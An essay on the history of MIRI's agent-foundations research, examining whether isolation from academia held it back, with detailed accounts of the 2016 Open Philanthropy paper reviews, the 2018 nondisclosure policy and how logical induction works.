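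Some of the joint papers, unlike a list of events, show whether anybody learned anything. One of them concerned a long-standing problem in game theory. When two players meet repeatedly and each tries to learn the other's strategy, each has to start by giving some probability to the strategy the other really uses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. But the best reply to a whole set of possible strategies is usually too complex to belong to that set, so two players who both reason well will each fail to consider the other's strategy.

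Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had been studying "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. The device may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Jan Leike, who was not on MIRI's staff, saw that these oracles could solve the game theory problem. If all the strategies are programs with access to such an oracle, the best reply to them is also such a program. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented the result at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016.

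Kumar, the specialist in proof-checking software, worked with Fallenstein on self-trust. They specified an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each system trusts the next, provided that none can put off a task forever by delegating it, and a computer checked the proof. In both cases, someone with academic training in a related field helped MIRI get a result it might not have reached alone. This gives some support to the isolation explanation, since more partners like these might have led to more such results.

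The research forum also brought criticism. At the first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed a way to use the length of proofs to determine what would happen if a program did something it does not do. Eisenstat, whom MIRI hired only in 2017, disproved this conjecture and then a revised version. So people outside the staff did find mistakes in MIRI's ideas. But Eisenstat was already taking part in MIRI's work, and most of the academics on MIRI's lists of contacts already cared about AI risk. MIRI had far fewer ties to logicians and probability theorists who knew the mathematics but had no particular interest in its mission.

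### Why MIRI kept some distance

Part of the difficulty was that MIRI's problems did not clearly belong in any university department. MIRI described its work as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. In the 2018 strategy update, Soares complained that AI had no venue for papers reporting that their authors had become a little less confused about something. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. Soares added that all the papers he had written for academic publication did a bad job of explaining what he had been confused about, and he apologised for this.

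That is a drawback of writing for referees, but it also made useful criticism harder to get, because a reader who doesn't know what a theorem is for can check the proof but can't suggest a better theorem.

At the 2013 strategy meeting, Karnofsky gave a different explanation for why academics weren't working on Friendly AI. According to MIRI's summary, he thought they mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the readiness to choose a problem for its importance, and that anyone who could get them to work on Friendly AI despite this would have many good researchers. Yudkowsky thought that many separate faults in academia combined to leave almost no one attempting the work.

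#### The plan for a small team

Yudkowsky described MIRI's mission as "just go do it", since nobody else was handling the problem. He had never had much hope of giving an unrelated AI project, decades later, results that would make its system safe. He wanted to gather people to do the research themselves rather than influence somebody else's project. Under this plan, universities could supply recruits and solve some separate problems, but MIRI could not count on them to finish the job.

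The argument for a small team was about safety. Carl Shulman, who had written several of the institute's early papers, expected such a team to set very high standards of proof and to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. In a large, open field, someone else can always continue working on a design that one team has abandoned.

Wei Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, asked how any team could meet such standards. Designing a Friendly AI means taking positions on many philosophical questions, and a powerful enough AI could make those positions permanent. Yet philosophers have hardly ever settled an important question for good. Dai, who had independently come up with some of the same decision theory ideas as Yudkowsky, worried that MIRI would get the answers wrong and believe they were right, not that it would fail and waste its donors' money.

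Yudkowsky replied that the philosophers who couldn't agree about free will seemed to be "entirely different sorts of creatures", so their failures told him little about his own prospects. He would have been nervous if Gary Drescher, whose view of free will matched his, had tried the same approach for decades and failed. Dai asked whether anyone besides Drescher was in that class, and pointed out that the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had also missed problems that others found later.

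This exchange shows a kind of isolation that counting papers would miss. If a research leader regards almost nobody as a peer, outside criticism will have little effect, however many conferences the staff attend. But Yudkowsky was answering a question about philosophy, and he might not have dismissed a logician who found a gap in a proof.

Christiano doubted Dai's premise, arguing that an AI might pursue what its owners would want if they thought for longer, so its builders would not have to settle the philosophy first. In a discussion of *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, also from 2013, someone argued more directly against relying on a small group. If a few people could solve all the problems in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could probably do it in a fraction of the time once it took the danger seriously.

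Dai did not want MIRI to hand the problems to universities either, because people who cared little about safety could use the results before the safety work was complete. MIRI's own leaders were not united behind the small-team plan, since Muehlhauser thought a nonprofit was unlikely to build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one.

#### The fear of helping dangerous AI

In the June 2015 discussion, Dai asked Soares how MIRI could know that its research did more good than harm. Soares conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty was quite likely to bring advanced AI sooner, but MIRI accepted that risk at the time and published. He said he would rather have advanced AI in ten years, built on solid foundations, than in twenty years, built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches bolted on at the end".

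### The nondisclosure policy

In 2018 MIRI weighed the same risk differently and announced that most of its research would be nondisclosed by default. It would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific gain in safety.

MIRI explained the danger of publishing its results with two examples. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how far the answer can be trusted but doesn't make computers faster. If a theory of alignment turned out like this, MIRI would want everyone to have it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it cannot do this by itself. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble.

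MIRI also wanted the new policy to help researchers think more freely. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, a researcher could tell colleagues about an idea at once and leave the question of danger until someone wanted to publish it. MIRI also expected to save the time it took to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. The evidence for these benefits comes from people who wanted the policy, and MIRI did not compare how much they achieved with and without it.

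In support of the policy, Soares wrote that early work in a science has often come from solitary or isolated people. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. The comparison is a poor argument for secrecy, because Faraday published his electrical research in a long series of Royal Society papers, and that is a large part of why Maxwell could build on it.

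The policy mainly affected the programme MIRI started in 2017. Agent foundations research stayed more open. Demski and Garrabrant set out the problems of embedded agency in public posts in 2018 and a paper in 2019, and Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded, continued to make most of it public. But at least one result on the original agenda remained unpublished. Soares said that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the first version of the self-trust problem, which MIRI also calls the tiling agents problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI's publication list has no such paper, so outsiders cannot tell whether the solution works or whether a logician would have recognised it.

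MIRI openly acknowledged that the policy would bring it less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere, make it harder to attract and assess new staff, and give donors less to judge it by. It thought it could offset some of the damage to recruitment, but expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. It still believed that the policy would speed up its research overall.

The policy changed who could criticise the work. In 2015 Eisenstat could refute a conjecture because it was on a public forum. After 2018 only colleagues could refute the new programme's claims, and MIRI still chose those colleagues partly because their research taste was close to its own. When Soares wrote in 2020 that the programme had largely failed, almost nobody outside MIRI could say whether a specialist in optimisation or programming languages would have seen the trouble early. The failure is therefore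 poor evidence that isolation held the research back, or that the problems are beyond human ability.

### How academics regarded MIRI

Academics also kept their distance from MIRI's field. Until quite recently, most of them dismissed alignment, and the people who worried about existential risk from AI, as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who was interviewed for Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to the suspicion people have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

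LessWrong contributed to this reputation. The article mentions that the site's users had endorsed, without enough support, the claims that AIs will be rational agents and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. According to Krueger, claims like these led some established researchers to conclude that people on the site were very confident despite knowing very little. Both claims are close to what agent foundations studies, so MIRI's theorists probably faced this reaction more than other safety researchers did.

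Academics did work on some of the problems that MIRI studied. Russell made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work, and researchers at his Berkeley centre published on value learning and on systems that accept correction, both of which were on MIRI's 2014 agenda. They showed much less interest in logical uncertainty and self-trust. This counts against the idea that MIRI's reputation alone kept academics away, because all of these problems were associated with MIRI.

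In 2023, Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Those who gave the first answer may be right that people outside their group don't have much to offer, but they have little opportunity to find out if they are wrong.

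By late 2025, attitudes to AI safety had changed greatly. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Machine learning researchers of all kinds were posting preprints before peer review, so MIRI's reliance on preprints would look less odd now than it did in 2013.

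However, most of this interest is in the language models that companies now sell, and it came too late to help MIRI's theory team, which left in 2024. Newer work has also drawn some of the old complaints. Researchers in natural language processing say that many newcomers who study the internals of language models ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods.

### Which periods were insular

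MIRI's theoretical research was insular up to 2012. The institute published book chapters and conference papers on other subjects, but it developed its decision theory largely among readers of LessWrong. In 2013 and 2014 its theoretical research was only partly insular. MIRI invited outsiders to workshops and posted its results publicly, but only one of its 21 theory papers from those two years appeared at a refereed conference, and none appeared in a journal.

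From 2015 to 2017, MIRI had too many ties to academia to be described as working apart from it. Ten of its 18 theory papers from those years reached a journal or a refereed conference, and it had academic advisers, paid associates elsewhere and joint papers with outsiders. A small university group could have had a similar record, though it would probably have had more contact with specialists who did not share its concerns.

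From 2018, MIRI as a whole chose to be insular. Its agent foundations team was less so, because it kept posting its main ideas publicly and wrote one of its 2021 papers with two outsiders. But the team released only three papers in its last six and a half years at MIRI, and none of them went to a journal or a refereed conference.

Logical induction dates from 2016, when MIRI was at its most open. This timing fits the view that isolation limited MIRI's research, but MIRI had also doubled its research team the year before, so the result may be due to the new staff rather than the outside contacts.

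## What computer scientists said of MIRI's papers in the 2016 Open Philanthropy review

In 2016, while MIRI was finishing its work on logical induction, Open Philanthropy was considering giving it a large grant. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research, so Open Philanthropy commissioned a review, which is probably the most systematic outside assessment of MIRI's theoretical work.

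### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-trust. Open Philanthropy said its four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher. It also recruited eight external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer. At the end, staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

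Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky had been among MIRI's critics at the 2013 strategy meeting. Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's executive director by 2016 and helped decide on the grant. Christiano, however, had collaborated with MIRI. The advisers knew the work better than most outsiders, but the academics' opinions are better evidence of what specialists with no stake in the earlier argument thought of it.

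Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hires might contribute and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on. So the five results were not the ones most likely to impress an academic. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, thought MIRI's paper on the grain-of-truth problem in game theory had a better chance with external reviewers than any of the papers they read. MIRI submitted that paper too, but Open Philanthropy chose not to have it reviewed.

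One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Another was an unpublished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and the reviews of it are not public. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the other three papers, five by academics and four by advisers.

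### The verdict

Both groups found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exceptions were a paper on theorem provers, which a specialist admired, and Kosoy's draft, which got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how productive MIRI had been overall. It summarized their answer by comparing the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time.

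The remark about supervision supports the view that working apart from academia limited MIRI's research. A good supervisor steers a student towards questions that can be answered, knows what others have tried, and catches mistakes early. If the advisers were right, MIRI's researchers were intelligent enough but lacked experienced guidance. But this was an impression from a discussion, and it covered only five selected results, so it would be unfair to compare one to three years of a student's time with everything MIRI's whole research team did in 18 months.

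Open Philanthropy also asked the academics how hard it would be for somebody else to get similar results.

| Paper | Reviewer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | External | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need well under a year of full-time work |
| Inductive coherence | Two external | One gave no answer and the other could not judge |
| Unbounded delays | External | A postdoc or junior professor who knew the field would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof |
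| Unbounded delays | External | Any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity would need a day or two |

The two estimates for the delays paper differ by a factor of about ten, though both are low. Soares did not dispute them and later said the proof had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing which question to ask, which the reviewers' estimates exclude because Open Philanthropy asked about someone already working on the question.

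### The theorem-prover paper

A theorem prover is a program that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks every step. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a theorem prover based on higher-order logic (HOL). They wanted HOL4 to accept the principle "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about its own logic. The Löbian obstacle arises because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that principle about itself in full.

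To obtain the principle, Fallenstein and Kumar add the assumption that a certain enormous infinite set exists. Set theorists often make assumptions of this kind. Inside HOL, they describe a second copy of HOL and use the assumption to construct a mathematical world in which the copy's statements can be interpreted. An earlier theorem shows that anything provable in the copy is true in that world. Their software then proves that a given statement means the same thing in that world as outside it, so if the statement is provable in the copy, it is also true outside.

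This works only once, because the copy cannot use the extra assumption to justify a copy of its own. But with a series of such assumptions, a program can approve a successor that needs one fewer assumption, which can approve another, and so on for as many steps as the designers provided for.

The external reviewer called the results an important milestone and the paper exceptionally well written. Specialists already knew that a system needs levels of some kind to check its own proofs, but as far as the reviewer was aware, nobody had built working software that could reason about itself to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. Few people have both the knowledge of proof theory and the programming skill that the work needed.

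The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual program that updates itself, and that they did not seem to have built a proof checker that could run inside HOL. Soares agreed. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Future of Life Institute had funded a follow-on project to build toy models of agents, but in September 2016 Soares reported that the project was going slowly because HOL needed more development.

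#### The expert co-author

Ramana Kumar was at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory when the paper appeared and was a major contributor to HOL. The paper relies on an earlier theorem from his research. He, Arthan and colleagues had described HOL within itself and proved its rules sound, improving on work by John Harrison. Fallenstein contributed an idea about self-replacing systems. Soares said that MIRI chose the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem-prover side.

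The paper that academics liked best had a co-author, Kumar, who was already an expert in its field. One would expect this if MIRI's problem was too little contact with specialists, but also if MIRI lacked people as good as Kumar, who brought rare skills as well as academic colleagues.

One paper is weak evidence, and this one had other advantages. Referees had already accepted it for a conference on interactive theorem proving, whereas the other two papers with public reviews were preprints. It came with working software, which computer scientists tend to value. Only one external specialist reviewed it, because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone with the right background, and a second might have been less enthusiastic.

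### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) is about how to assign sensible probabilities to claims about programs that take too long to run. A common requirement is that probabilities on mathematical statements be coherent, meaning that every theorem gets probability 1 and that, if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. But if a program halts, the correct statement of its output is a theorem, so coherence rules out logical uncertainty about that output.

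One way around this is a program that keeps revising its probabilities and becomes coherent only in the limit. That requirement is too weak, because such a program can give a statement any probability until it finds a proof. Inductive coherence also requires that, if some fast method can produce an endless list of statements that stand in a certain logical relation, the program's probabilities come to fit that relation, even when the proofs are too long to find.

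For example, suppose a program, given a number, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. It can't output both 0 and 1 for the same number, so for large enough numbers, the probabilities of the claims "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" should add up to no more than about 1, even before anyone has run the program.

The algorithm that achieves this generates random programs and treats whatever they print as claims about mathematics. It accepts a program's claims unless it can find a conflict with those it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that the algorithm eventually accepts it. A reviewer worked out that the running time is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

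Neither external reviewer found an error, and an adviser thought the paper much better written than the average conference submission, but both reviewers were lukewarm. One saw no reason why these properties were the right ones to ask for. This reviewer also objected that someone who has to act soon can't tell how far an early estimate is from its final value, and suspected that no algorithm could determine this in general. The other wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods do not, and said the paper should have cited research on proof complexity, which studies how long proofs have to be.

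Someone who knows nothing about a very distant digit of pi should give a 10% chance to its being a 7, but Garrabrant and colleagues had themselves pointed out that they had no reason to expect their method to do so. The delays paper was about learning frequencies of this kind. Soares said that neither paper was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest way to respect logical relations did not work with the simplest way to learn frequencies. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

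Reviewers who assessed one paper at a time could not easily see the conflict between the two methods. An adviser who did notice it thought it was perhaps more interesting than the inductive coherence paper. Outsiders could have judged it more easily if MIRI had written a paper about it.

### The unbounded-delays paper

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied how a program could learn to predict the results of huge computations by watching smaller ones finish. They treated this as a problem in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a series of predictions and gets feedback along the way. The learner usually consults a panel of forecasters and tries to do almost as well as the best of them. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short.

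Larger computations take longer to finish, so the learner gets feedback later and later. In an external reviewer's example, the learner makes one prediction at each step and has to wait exp(n) steps to find out whether prediction n was right. After T steps, it knows roughly ln(T) outcomes. After a million steps, it has made a million predictions but knows only about 14 outcomes, so it has learned almost nothing about which forecasters to trust.

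#### Why total scores mislead

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that delayed feedback can do worse than slow a learner down. In their example, forecasters predict a fair coin once, a second coin ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. They learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The loss on each prediction is the squared error, so an honest forecaster who always says 50% loses 0.25 each time. A gambler who always says "heads" loses nothing on each prediction if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

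After six coins, 100,000 of the 111,111 predictions concern the sixth coin. The honest forecaster has lost about 27,778 points. If the sixth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 11,111 points, even if all five earlier coins landed tails. The gambler therefore looks much better than the honest forecaster at least half of the time, despite knowing nothing about the coins.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by counting far fewer predictions. When it compares two forecasters, it picks a prediction on which they disagree, waits for the outcome, and only then picks another. Each coin counts at most once, so a gambler can no longer make up for many mistakes with one lucky toss. EvOp follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best.

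If at least one forecaster on the panel makes the best possible predictions for some kind of question, EvOp's predictions for that kind eventually become as good. But this can take a very long time. In the coin example, EvOp needs more than ten billion billion predictions to collect evidence from twenty coins. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their speed guarantees weak was "an understatement". They also had no version that would find the best forecaster on a panel where none was perfect.

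#### Gaps in the proof

The external reviewer who gave the delay example found several problems in the proof and concluded that it did not establish the result. The most important ones concerned a step meant to show that the best forecaster's score cannot get too bad. The argument resembles one about a fair game, in which a player's expected gain in each round is zero given everything known so far. According to the reviewer, the definitions also included information about the number of rounds, which depends on the future, so the expected gain might not be zero. The proof also applied a formula for a fixed number of rounds to a random number of rounds, and it assumed without proof that the rounds formed a Markov chain.

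Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote a note to show that the definitions used only information available at the time and that the rounds did form a Markov chain. The current version of the paper also handles the random number of rounds much as the reviewer suggested, by treating each possible number separately and adding up the results. The preprint appeared in April 2016, and MIRI had published all this by September.

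#### Missed literature and the standard forecaster

The reviewer also thought MIRI had described earlier research incorrectly. MIRI wrote in the preprint that a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári assumed bounded delays, but one of that paper's theorems allows unbounded delays if they grow more slowly than the number of steps. MIRI had also overlooked a 2015 paper by Quanrud and Khashabi. MIRI cites that paper in the current version but still writes that Joulani and colleagues assume bounded delays. This mistake did not affect MIRI's result, since the delays in the coin example grow too fast for the 2013 theorem to apply.

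A more serious complaint was that the paper never discussed the field's standard method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster. This method averages the predictions of every forecaster on the panel, giving each one exponentially less weight as its losses add up. Soares replied, correctly, that the coin example was built to make this method fail. After the sixth coin lands heads, the method puts nearly all its weight on the gambler and then predicts heads a million times for the seventh coin. The paper makes this argument about any method that weights forecasters by regret, but doesn't name the one every specialist would look for.

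The other external reviewer doubted the coin example, reasoning that an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.25 per prediction and a gambler 0.5, so the honest forecaster should win on average. This is correct if the rival is chosen before the coins land. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the rival afterwards, from a panel that includes one gambler who always says heads and another who always says tails. One of the two always guesses the last and longest run correctly, and so beats the honest forecaster by at least 15% of the maximum possible loss. Researchers in online learning call the measure pseudo-regret when the rival is fixed in advance and expected regret when the rival is chosen afterwards. If the paper had used these terms, the reviewer might not have been misled.

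Soares admitted that MIRI's notation was stranger than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield", though he said some of the differences from standard work were deliberate. He agreed with nearly everything the second reviewer said, including that the algorithm was easy to come up with and added little to existing knowledge.

These reviews give some support to the view that isolation from academia limited MIRI's research. The reviewer who knew the literature best said that neither of the paper's main results had appeared before. The same reviewer had expected the faults in the proof to take considerable effort to repair, but they turned out to be fairly easy to fix. A co-author from online learning would probably have caught the gaps, the missing references and the odd notation before anyone else saw them, but the result would still have been minor.

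The academics had blind spots too. The reviewer who doubted the coin example believed that nobody else had studied unbounded delays, and thought the setting too general for useful theory. Two years later, Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) studied a related problem in *Distributed asynchronous optimization with unbounded delays*, presented at a leading machine learning conference. Their delays arise when many computers train one model together and some send in updates that are out of date. They started from a widely used training method instead of an idealised reasoner like MIRI's.

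### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked MIRI to predict them. Soares estimated the chances that an external reviewer would find each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strongly positive |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both lukewarm |
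| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both mostly negative |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares was roughly right about inductive coherence, and he foresaw the complaint that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications from online learning. But he was too pessimistic about the theorem-prover paper, which he had given only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one of them did. These errors suggest that MIRI's researchers did not have a good sense of what other fields would value or criticise.

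Soares had warned in advance that outsiders would be unimpressed. If they would have been unimpressed whether or not the research was good, their reviews are weak evidence about its quality. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem and said it saw no better way to assess the research. However, the review of the theorem-prover paper counts against the idea that outsiders could not appreciate MIRI's work without long conversations. The reviewer understood the paper's purpose, saw what was new in it, and suggested a sensible next step. The paper belonged to an established field, and one of its authors knew how to write for it.

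Yudkowsky gave another reason not to judge the papers by their difficulty. In an email that Soares quoted, he predicted that the techniques usable in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think anyone could have found them. He thought that when MIRI's mathematics looked hard, MIRI was still confused and grasping at complicated results.

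There is some truth in this, since many important ideas look obvious afterwards, but most ideas that look obvious are not important. The usual test of importance is whether other people go on to use the idea, and it was too early to apply that test because none of the papers was more than about a year old.

### Relevance, execution and ability

The advisers mainly doubted the work's relevance. Both advisers who reviewed the theorem-prover paper respected it, and one considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew. Yet neither expected the problem it addressed to matter much, because they thought practical AI systems would rely on rough rules and learned judgement rather than proofs. One suggested easier ways around the problem, such as giving a system enough assumptions for a fixed number of successors, or letting it improve only some of its parts. Soares replied that MIRI had tried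 improving parts separately and found it didn't help, and that providing for a fixed number of successors only treated a symptom.

The adviser who reviewed the inductive coherence paper objected that it concerned what a system does with unlimited time. A system could miss many patterns and still be safe if it was suitably uncertain, while one that met MIRI's standard might treat something false as certain until it had computed for longer. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which fixed a popular learning method's tendency to overestimate how good its options were. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but thought other machine learning researchers would do it anyway.

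Soares said the real disagreement was about whether anyone could make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. Better mathematicians or more co-authors would not have settled either question. This part of the criticism therefore supports the view that MIRI chose its agenda badly, but offers little evidence about the people it hired.

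The criticisms of execution are better evidence of isolation, because an experienced colleague in the right field could have helped with problems such as the faulty proof, the misread literature, the unfamiliar notation and the missing examples. One adviser thought the proof in the delays paper was more complicated than the usual approach, but couldn't tell whether the authors didn't know the literature well enough or needed something different for their stronger result. Being at a university was not enough to prevent such problems. A reviewer found relevant work missing from the inductive coherence paper, which lists Garrabrant at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Demski at the University of Southern California.

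Only a few remarks concerned ability. The best known is from an external reviewer of the inductive coherence paper, who wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities." The reviewer had looked at two or three other MIRI papers, but not very carefully, and asked readers to take the comment with a huge grain of salt. The reviewer was also enthusiastic about the general area and praised the computer scientists on MIRI's "steering committee".

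Sensibility here seems to mean a sense of which questions are worth asking, such as whether an algorithm could ever run in a reasonable time. People usually acquire it by working with others who have it, so the remark fits a lack of training or contact better than a lack of talent. Soares agreed that MIRI thought differently from most of the field but argued that this was an advantage. He described MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning easy discoveries in places where established researchers would not look.

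The estimate of a day or two for a graduate student is weak evidence about the authors' ability, because it concerns a single result and people who can do hard mathematics also publish easy results. The public reviews also give little support to the ability-ceiling explanation. The reviewers thought that MIRI had posed its questions too generally or asked the wrong ones, which is different from thinking that the problems were too hard for human beings.

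### The grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. So the review may have helped keep the team small, which is relevant to the view that too few people worked on these problems.

Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly for reasons other than the papers. It remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's technical work, but it credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early and in detail, and wanted more people with unusual approaches in the field. It also thought its judgment of the research might be wrong. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

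Open Philanthropy's reservations included MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia and its lack of hands-on machine learning experience, with Taylor as the one exception. It also thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of alignment or afraid to be associated with it. Open Philanthropy was concerned about engagement because it believed safety research works best when it stays close to the newest machine learning. More contact with logicians might have improved MIRI's proofs, but it would have done little to address that concern. Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in 2017, partly because of a favourable outside review of logical induction.

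## How specialists received logical induction and functional decision theory

MIRI's theorists are best known for logical induction, the subject of that favourable review, and functional decision theory, a proposed rule for rational choice. Most papers in the 2016 review were minor, so specialists' reactions to these two results are a fairer test of what the team could do at its best.

### How logical induction works

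Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees every consequence of what it knows, so it can't represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary stock market to describe a reasoner that can sensibly remain unsure about such results.

Each day, a program posts prices for mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means the program gives it a 75% chance. A slower process proves theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The prices should become sensible long before the proofs arrive.

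A trader is a program that uses the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. It is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, even though the statement is proved on day 10. The market fails the test because a trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk but gains without limit. From day 10 on, each share costs 50 cents and is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day.

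A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either statement separately.

Some statements about their own prices could make stable prices impossible. For example, "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if the price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices, so that a trader who goes from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

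Their algorithm finds prices that pass the test by merging efficient traders into one large trader. It works through a list of all such traders, adding more each day, and gives each one a limited budget and shrinks the trades of those further down the list. It then searches for prices that limit the merged trader's gain, whatever turns out to be true, to half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. The merged trader's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any single trader could gain without limit, the merged trader could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader and can lose only a limited amount on the others. So no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

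It follows that the prices handle distant digits of pi correctly, which MIRI could not show for its earlier method, inductive coherence. Suppose the market prices an endless series of statements, each that some extremely distant digit is a 7, and no efficient method can pick out the digits that are more likely to be 7s. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait until the slow process had worked out the digit, and then buy another. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would make 2 cents a share on average, and its gains would grow without limit. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, well before the digits themselves can be computed.

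Similar arguments give many other results. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner, some of which conflict with one another. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and nobody can exploit it in practice, which are two of the 17, and proved that ten more follow. One of the academics in the 2016 review had seen no reason to ask for the particular properties in the inductive coherence paper. That complaint applies much less to logical induction, because a single rule with a clear motive produces nearly all of its properties.

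### Its limits

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical induction was not intended for practical use. Each day the algorithm tries possible sets of prices one by one until it finds one that works, and they described its running time as "abysmal". It also works on all statements at once, even when someone with an urgent decision to make would want it to concentrate on the few that matter.

It also gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes. In the pi example, prices eventually approach 10 cents, but that could take a week or many billions of years.

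Part of this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any chosen distance from $1, a day by which the statement's price would be within that distance if the statement had a proof. One could then find out whether any statement has a proof by searching for one while checking the price against the deadlines for smaller and smaller distances. The search would find any proof that exists, and if there were none, the price would stay some distance below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can settle this question for every statement of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines. Guarantees for narrower classes of statement may still be possible, and Garrabrant and colleagues left the trade-off between running time and speed of learning as an open problem.

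Progress on this was slow. Critch, who had written the paper with four others, later wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) with David Krueger. *ARCHES* pointed out that the theory still set no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources could do, and gave no effective estimate of how much computation such a reasoner would need for a given task. A theory that did both could let researchers predict the results of some machine learning experiments without running them.

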